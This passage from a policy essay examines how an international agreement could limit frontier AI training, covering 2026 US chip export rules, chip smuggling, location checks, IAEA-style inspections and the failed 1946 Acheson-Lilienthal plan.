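The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of AI chips on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) calls the restricted products "super intelligence" chips, although the rule covers ordinary AI chips. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to give significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees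 a high risk of diversion.

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s, while Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* gives about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Both can be right if the second figure counts Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast as H100s.

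In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run. A data centre could still rent that much compute to Chinese customers without a licence. The threshold is low enough to obstruct work on the largest models but far too high to enforce a strict international ban. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company could not avoid the threshold simply by dividing a large run between linked sites.

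The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, which suggests that the rental trade was much larger than the licensed sales. Nvidia said it expected no overall loss because other customers were waiting for its chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, in remarks quoted in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Congress was less satisfied. In early December its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports:

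- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and further restrict remote access.
- The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking tools to China. The United States would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan first, then apply its own controls to their companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden country.

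### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody outside the smuggling trade can count its sales. If one developer had obtained all 140,000 chips, it could have carried out four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

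In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The House committee says Nvidia's licence applications named companies that may have been fronts for smugglers.

The controls clearly made the best chips scarce and expensive in mainland China. By the end of October, sellers there were asking roughly $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, and roughly $3 million for a server with Blackwell chips. However, Beijing's own import limits contributed to the price of the H200, and buyers could still find Blackwell servers.

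The United States has been slow to enforce its controls on chip exports. In 2024 American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company, and Trump suggested that the department might have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). An international inspectorate could face similar delays if governments had to weigh every suspected violation against a trade deal.

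### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it an encrypted question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip had not gone to mainland China. Delaying the answer would only make the chip seem farther away, and a smuggler can't make the signal travel faster than light.

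This gives only a rough area, not an address. It also fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. An unplugged chip doesn't respond at all, so inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit. Even a perfect check would show only where the chip was, and a Chinese company could still be using it from abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but at the end of November Nvidia announced that its smaller cloud customers outside the United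 States must install software that can report a chip's location.

The version of the bill examined in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would let the Commerce Department choose alternatives to electronic checks, such as periodic inspections, and would give it up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that owners who knew when auditors were coming could first move anything incriminating off-site. Random inspections would fix that weakness.

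### China's own chips and the effect of the controls

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes many of them on older lithography machines. Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. These figures cover different years, and Huawei's output may include chips made with processors it had obtained from TSMC. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could keep Huawei from meeting its plans.

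Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. If he is right, the controls have helped keep China far behind in hardware. But Huawei could still threaten a joint project's monopoly. Its 910C chip is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100, so 600,000 of them could supply about 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep its monopoly, the project would need to stop China from reaching a fixed amount of compute. That is much harder than keeping the United States ahead of China in compute, which is all the United States needs to win a race.

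The controls have also failed to keep Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, far behind American ones. Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage, so they would probably have progressed faster without the controls. Nobody can say how much faster, because they also used smuggled and rented chips and learned from American models.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose AI regulation met standards set by an International AI Agency could import the most advanced chips. He compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

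Under one proposal, an international agreement would introduce controls on AI chips gradually. Manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Sellers would then record each change of owner, and auditors would check samples at random. Later chips would have built-in security features. Eventually, the agreement would reinforce the agency's other monitoring.

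Suppose Brazil wanted 50,000 chips. It would pass a law requiring developers to report large training runs and assess their risks, and the agency would check that Brazilian regulators enforced it. The suppliers would then ship the chips and register them. If auditors later found 5,000 missing and Brazil could not account for them, the suppliers could stop the next delivery.

Brazil could get chips by following the rules, whatever its relations with Washington, and China could too, in principle. Under the current controls, a Chinese company cannot gain access to Blackwell chips through good conduct.

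However, losing future deliveries would be a slow punishment. A state with 32,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, long before it missed the next shipment. The agreement would do more to encourage states to join than to stop a determined cheat.

It is also unclear how the rules would apply to the United States. American companies own more AI chips than anyone else, and Taiwan makes most of them, so an import rule could formally cover these chips. But Taiwan could hardly refuse to supply the United States because an international agency had withheld a certificate, since Taiwan depends on American military support and TSMC depends on American tools and customers. An American government that opposed global AI governance would be unlikely to accept a certificate requirement.

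If only the joint project were allowed to train frontier models, it would need stricter terms than Belfield's agreement, which would let licensed companies train them too. The agency would have to certify only countries that banned such training outside the project, so buyers would have to give up more to get the same chips.

### Would controls drive China away?

Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute encourage states to evade them or develop a separate supply. China's response to the H200 suggests that this is already happening. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors, even though the companies needed more computing power than domestic suppliers could provide.

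This policy predates the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions, and would probably want its own suppliers even if the United States lifted every control. But the restrictions gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips even though they were worse than Nvidia's, and those purchases help Huawei pay to develop better ones.

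American officials who supported the H200 sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That would work only if Beijing trusted the supply. Within about four years, the United States banned the H200 and then allowed it, and Nvidia then stopped shipments. The United States announced its November rule on rented chips only three days before the rule took effect. China's foreign ministry said the rule broke agreements between the two countries. Whether or not it did, a Chinese planner would be unwise to rely on American chips for anything important.

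Controls on chipmaking tools slow the growth of an independent chip supply more directly than controls on chips do, and without EUV machines China has no easy way to catch up. ASML still expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, so the remaining trade is large. Tighter limits would give the members of a joint project more time, but they would also strengthen Beijing's belief that the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy.

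Suppliers could guarantee China a supply of AI chips in return for inspection. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states whose normal supply fails, which gives them one less reason to build enrichment plants. A similar reserve of AI chips would be out of date within a few years, so the guarantee would have to cover future production. A treaty could do this by letting suppliers stop deliveries only after the inspectorate had found a serious violation.

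The chips could also have physical limits on how many a buyer could link together, an idea Sastry and colleagues discuss. Chinese hospitals and businesses could then run AI models on them, but a developer would find it harder to combine them for a large training run. Nobody has shown that such limits would hold if a state that owned the chips spent years trying to bypass them.

The members would do best to make such an offer soon, while China still needs foreign chips and large training runs still need thousands of chips. If Chinese factories can eventually meet all of China's demand, access to Nvidia's products will be little incentive, and counting all the world's AI chips will require inspectors in those factories too.

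## Inspection, from nuclear safeguards to data centres

A register of AI chips is useful only if somebody checks it against the chips. The IAEA has checked states' records of uranium and plutonium since the early 1960s, and most proposals for inspecting AI borrow from its methods.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state under full safeguards gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and reports every later change. Inspectors visit the sites to check the list. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and measure radiation to find out how enriched the uranium is. Between visits, cameras film the places where material could leave, and seals with unique markings show whether anyone has opened a container.

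Inspectors check each site's books with a sum called the material balance:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and ends the year with 515 kg. Somebody may have taken the missing 5 kg, or the measurements may have been slightly wrong.

Measurement errors become a serious problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure its balance to within about 1%, the typical error is 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be at least about 3.3 times that error, or 264 kg. That is enough plutonium for dozens of bombs, so inspectors at these plants also depend heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

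The agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, allowing for waste. Its deadlines for detecting a loss are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
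| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and well over a third of it goes to safeguards. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together currently invest the equivalent of that entire budget roughly every six hours, so an AI inspectorate of the same size would cost very little compared with what the industry invests. Governments might still fail to pay. According to an automated summary on the website AllMind, members owed the IAEA roughly €135 million in contributions in late 2025, enough to threaten its payroll.

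### What Iraq hid

Iraq accepted full safeguards, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found it in order. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at a large plant at Tarmiya. It used electromagnetic machines like those the Manhattan Project had built at Oak Ridge, a method so old and inefficient that few people expected anyone to try it again.

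The inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. A defector told them what to look for. In June they photographed lorries carrying the machines away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired shots into the air. They later learned that Iraq, after invading Kuwait in 1990, had also planned to seize the highly enriched fuel under safeguards and make a bomb before anyone could respond.

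The IAEA then began to use satellite pictures and intelligence from member states, and to ask for the plans of new facilities before construction started. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces with cloth swabs, which can pick up microscopic particles of uranium. Such evidence contributed to a long dispute over undeclared material in Iran, the subject of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

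In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states also declare activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture. It lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. According to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, 182 states had full safeguards in 2025 and 138 of them also had the protocol in force. The agency was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

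An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the IAEA before 1991. It would also need the right and some means to look for undeclared chips.

### What happened when inspectors lost access

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two sites where it seemed to have stored the waste, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, inspectors stayed to monitor its frozen reactor, but North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It let inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. The agency has since had to rely mainly on satellite images.

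Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months because it did not match the physical evidence, but they could not make the government open the two sites or stay in the treaty.

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would need to enrich it further for a typical weapon. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in July (IAEA, 2025). A year after the strikes, inspectors still had not seen the stockpile.

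Inspectors regained access to part of Iran's nuclear programme for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA board. Iran then cancelled the arrangement after Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear sites. Between the agency's February and June reports, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, according to the Armenian broadcaster Radio Azatutyun. The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped.

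An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 led to a new argument about access. Two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow inspections, Grossi said the agreement required them. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that inspectors would first check whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. In RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), former officials said one of the hardest tasks would be to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been.

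The same gap in inspections would do more damage in AI. After a year, inspectors can still weigh uranium if they can find it. In a year without inspection, an AI developer could finish four 90-day training runs on the same chips, copy the resulting models elsewhere and delete the records. An AI treaty should therefore treat a loss of access as a violation after a few days, even without proof that anyone cheated.

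Iran's government argues that its safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime and complains that Grossi did not condemn the attacks, according to a statement published by the Iranian news agency ILNA. Other governments have now seen two countries bomb sites that were under inspection, and they may worry that a list of their data centres could be used to choose targets. The largest data centres are easy to see anyway, so this fear would matter most for small or military ones.

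### Chip registers and data-centre visits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have inspectors check both that declared chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. It proposes six layers of checks, so that if one fails, another may still expose a violation.

A chip register would help with both tasks, and the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on chip tracking to enforce its training limits. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would show whether chips had gone missing between the factory and the buyer, but not how the buyer used them. Companies already hold much of the information, but nobody has combined it into an international register.

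Governments and companies might not want rivals to know how many chips they own, so they could deposit an encrypted list of their chips and reveal only the entries that inspectors choose at random. Inspectors could use standard cryptography to confirm that nobody had altered those entries since the deposit.

Checking chips at random would also make visits efficient. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 320 elsewhere, enough to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Each random check has a 0.32% chance of picking a missing chip, so 935 checks, covering less than 1% of the registered chips, would have a 95% chance of revealing that at least one is missing. This assumes that each chip has an identity that is hard to fake.

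Inspection visits need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible but argue that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors would have to visit often. Monthly visits could catch a 90-day training run when it was no more than a third complete. But a developer with three times as many chips could finish the same run in a month, between two visits, so the largest sites would need permanent sensors or resident inspectors.

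Concerns about trade secrets have blocked inspection before: in the 1990s American drug companies, fearing they would lose commercial information, lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield would limit data-centre inspections to the largest sites and to randomly chosen chips or racks, which inspectors would check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Chemical-weapons inspectors already visit commercial plants under rules that let the owners cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

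Armed forces would probably refuse even that. A treaty could let each state keep some military data centres closed to inspectors if together they held too few chips for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a state might keep several thousand H100s uninspected without much danger. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, even 320 would be too many to leave uninspected, and a modern army probably needs more than that.

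### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know which chips a site has, they can draw up a balance for computing work:

unexplained compute = compute available − declared work − idle time

Power meters can show roughly how much work the chips did in total. So that inspectors can check the declared work, a developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training and give them a digital fingerprint of each copy. The inspectors would later pick an interval at random, and a secure computer inside the data centre would repeat that part of the training from the saved copy and report only whether the result matched the next one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such a combination, in which secure chips test the declared work and sensors show whether it adds up to the expected total.

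This balance, like the one at a plutonium plant, would be too imprecise to reveal a small theft. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the sensors were accurate to 1%, the typical error would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be obvious because it would use a third of the site's capacity.

Belfield describes a simpler check: an auditor sends encrypted challenges to random chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the check protects secrets well but is of little use at a site whose chips are always busy. Sensors on network cables could help there, because chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering customers' questions. That difference is shrinking, however, because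 reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice tasks.

Developers worry that any device able to monitor their chips could also be used to steal from them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes an approach in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep weights, training data and customers' data private. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods adds that an AI system might classify the chips' workload and report only the category. Both sides would have to trust that system, which would be difficult if either had built it.

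In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is true in principle and for small models, but for the largest ones, generating a complete proof would take far more computing than the work being checked.

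Russia, the United States and the IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a warhead. They developed instruments that measured the secret details internally and showed the inspector only a red or green light. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but the three parties ended the project in 2002 without using them in real inspections. Each side needed to be sure that the other had not tampered with the instruments, and an AI inspectorate would have to solve the same problem with far more complicated machines.

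*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with a serious effort, could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. The timeline of a few years depends on governments paying for equipment and installing it in rivals' data centres. Until they do, inspectors could count chips and read power meters, but could not reliably tell a hostile state's permitted training from its forbidden training.

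### Satellites, electricity and people

Satellites can find data centres that no one has declared. During the Cold War the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the first arms-control agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other equipment that each side operated itself. A data centre big enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs large cooling units, transformers and power lines, and private researchers already estimate the size of such sites from satellite images. This method works today and exposes nothing inside the building, but it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

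Electricity records can narrow the search, because a utility knows who its largest customers are. But a state hiding a site could withhold the records or put the chips in a factory that already used a lot of power. A group of 320 chips needs only about half a megawatt, as much as a large office building, so neither pictures nor electricity records would reveal it.

Employees can report violations that monitoring equipment misses. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, argues that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks, and recommends whistle-blower protection among other mechanisms. A large training run involves many engineers who know its purpose. An inspectorate could offer them private interviews, rewards and asylum, and accept only information about violations so that they would not need to disclose unrelated secrets. But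 few engineers in an authoritarian state would take the risk, and the government could staff a small secret team entirely with people it trusted.

Intelligence agencies would look for the same things, but they can be wrong. In early 2003 the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who had been back in the country for several months, reported no evidence of this, and they were right. An AI inspectorate should accept tips from governments but confirm them with its own evidence before accusing anyone, so that its accusations don't depend on which states have the best spies.

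How well all these methods work depends greatly on the size of the secret run.

| Method | 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (32,000 H100s) | 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days (320 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Would probably show so many missing | Too few to stand out in a worldwide count |
| Visits | Would find a run at a declared site | Could find missing chips with random samples |
| Compute balance | Large gap, even at a big site | Hidden by measurement error at a big site |
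| Satellites and power data | 50 megawatts, hard to hide | Half a megawatt, easy to hide |
| Whistle-blowers | Many people would know | Perhaps a few dozen would know |

### How much several layers catch together

Suppose an inspectorate has three independent layers of checks, each of which catches half of all violations. The share that gets past all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together the layers catch 87.5%.

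Suppose that 30% of violations involve unregistered chips in an unknown building, where none of the three layers can detect them. If each layer still catches half of all violations, it must catch five in seven of the visible ones and miss two in seven. All three layers together miss (2/7)³, or about 2%, of the visible violations. They therefore catch about 98% of the visible 70%, or about 68% of all violations. Adding more layers with the same blind spot could not raise this above 70%.

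If inspectors used the register to decide where to go, an error in it would make both visits and compute checks less effective. Satellites and whistle-blowers do not depend on the register, so an inspectorate should spend part of its limited budget on them, even if they catch fewer violations on their own.

Additional layers also produce more false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites in a year, an inspectorate covering 1,000 data centres would have about 30 false alarms to investigate that year. If only two of the 1,000 sites were violators, nearly all the suspects would be innocent. The inspectorate would need a quick and private way to clear them, or governments would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

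### The expert plan of September 2026

In September 2026, news reports described a plan by American and Chinese experts for "nuclear-style safeguards" on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the plan was two sets of proposals, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The proposals appear to come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security.

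The proposals concern military accidents. Sisson wants to let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and health care. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different practices, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

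As The Straits Times reports them, the proposals contain nothing like IAEA safeguards, with no inspectorate, register or limit on training. Their closest nuclear precedents are the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A hotline may be of limited use, since Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that they will not talk until their leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days.

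Neither government publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. When Trump and Xi met later that month, the two sides agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither measure has any means of verification or enforcement. It calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

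In a November paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the United States and China could turn general promises into claims that can be checked. They examine three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust, and caution that existing methods vary in maturity and need more testing. They have no government mandate, but joint research would be a sensible place to start, since neither country is likely to install monitoring equipment that only the other has examined.

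### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Critics often point out that software, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model, but that training a frontier model takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. Nuclear safeguards have a similar limit, because bomb designs can also be copied freely and the IAEA controls only material. But a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas a stolen model needs only a few chips to run. Inspection could therefore slow the creation of dangerous models, but it could not contain one whose weights had already spread.

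Peaceful and dangerous AI use the same hardware. Centrifuges can also serve both purposes, but the IAEA can sample the uranium they enrich. Inspectors have no comparable test for a data centre, so dual use is a stronger objection to AI inspection than to nuclear safeguards. Methods for checking what a data centre computes would have to improve a great deal to answer it.

It is also hard to agree on what counts as dangerous. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is a convention that has been good enough for decades, even though the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg. A compute threshold could become outdated in a year or two. Belfield expects tests of new models to provide evidence about danger, while MIRI considers measuring what frontier models can do a difficult, unsolved problem. An exclusive project would partly avoid this difficulty, because inspectors would only have to check whether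 an outside developer had exceeded an agreed amount of compute, not judge whether its model was dangerous. Somebody would still have to choose and update that amount.

Some critics say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. The record supports a narrower claim of success, that safeguards have made it difficult to take bomb material unnoticed from declared sites. States that wanted weapons have therefore mostly used hidden sites or left the treaty. But a hidden data centre could finish its work in months, whereas a state that built a hidden nuclear plant needed years to make a bomb with it.

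The IAEA applies full safeguards mainly to states without nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France let it inspect only facilities they have selected, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. The United States and China would be the most important countries for an AI inspectorate to inspect, but neither has given the IAEA access close to what that inspectorate would need.

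A better precedent for inspecting data centres is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors outside one in Utah checked what came out of the gates. Both countries accepted intrusive inspection because it was mutual and limited to a few agreed questions. Resident inspectors could monitor deliveries to the largest American and Chinese data centres in the same way, without seeing the work inside.

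### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would have three tasks modelled on those of the IAEA. It would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and help more countries to use and benefit from the technology. He expects the agency to develop in five steps:

1. National AI safety institutes test the most capable models.
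2. They share data and agree on how to run the tests.
3. Governments turn the best methods into common standards at international summits.
4. The agency compares companies' published policies with what they do, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres.

By the end of 2026, only the first two steps had made much progress. Even the testing was uneven, because Britain's institute received some American models before release but not others.

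In a rival proposal, Robert Trager and co-authors call for an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The model is civil aviation, where an international body checks how well each government supervises its own airlines. The organisation would need fewer inspectors and learn fewer secrets, but it would depend on national regulators to report violations by their own companies. A government secretly backing a forbidden project would be unlikely to report it. Direct inspection therefore seems necessary for an exclusive joint project, at least in countries able to build frontier AI.

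Belfield's agency, like his chip agreement, would let companies train the largest models if they met its standards, so it would need stricter rules to protect a joint project. It would also have to inspect the project itself, which might have more money and better AI than the inspectors.

The gradual approach has a good precedent in the IAEA, whose first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its model agreement for full inspections came 13 years after its founding. There may be less time with AI. Even by optimistic technical estimates, developing and installing the monitoring equipment alone would take a few years, and Altman expects early superintelligence by then.

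Belfield's agency, like his US-led partnership, would probably begin with American allies and without China, partly because China objects to the export controls. It could usefully test its methods on data centres whose owners cooperated. But its inspectors would have no right to enter China, the country most likely to build a rival to the joint project, and from outside they could at best detect only the larger training runs there.

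## Whether states would join and comply

Inspectors can enter only the countries that agree to admit them. For a joint project to be the only one developing advanced AI, the United States and China would both have to accept limits on a technology they consider vital, and keep to those limits when breaking them seemed advantageous. Governments faced a similar choice over atomic energy in 1946, and the first plan they debated was closer to an exclusive joint project than the IAEA is.

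### One owner for atomic energy

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the US State Department, asked a panel to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the government's power company in the Tennessee Valley, led the panel, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the physics. Their report, published that March, concluded that promises and inspection would not be enough. Any country with its own enrichment plants could quickly build a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it planned to do.

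The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control dangerous nuclear operations worldwide, from uranium mines to plutonium-producing reactors. States could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. The authority would also study nuclear explosives, so that no outsider could know more about them than it did.

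The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its own soil, the others would be alerted and would have time to respond, because it would still have to make the bombs. A joint AI project could spread its data centres in the same way, but a government that seized one might obtain a finished model, which would leave the others less time to respond.

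President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of it but added swift and certain punishment for violators, and he wanted to prevent any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. Acheson thought this was a mistake. He believed that only a war could stop a great power that broke the agreement, whatever punishment the treaty set out, so the clause would only give Moscow a reason to refuse.

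Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Inspection could come later, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet government had understandable objections to the American plan. It would have had to open its territory to surveys and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs, about nine at the time, until the controls were working. Countries friendly to the United States held most of the votes at the United Nations and would probably have dominated the authority too. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

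The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further. In 1947 Moscow offered regular inspection of plants that states would continue to own. The United States and its allies rejected this as too weak, although it resembled the system the IAEA later adopted.

Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up a few days before the vote. Still, the plan would have required the weaker side to make its concessions first, and a joint AI project could repeat that mistake. If China had to admit inspectors and stop its frontier work while American companies kept the models they had already trained, Chinese officials would see the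 terms as a trap, as Gromyko did.

The failure in 1946 also counts against winning first and negotiating afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use it to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would give in to intimidation and would not launch a preventive war. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, a clearer lead than any country has in AI today, but it could not persuade the Soviet Union to accept its terms.

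### The smaller bargain that followed

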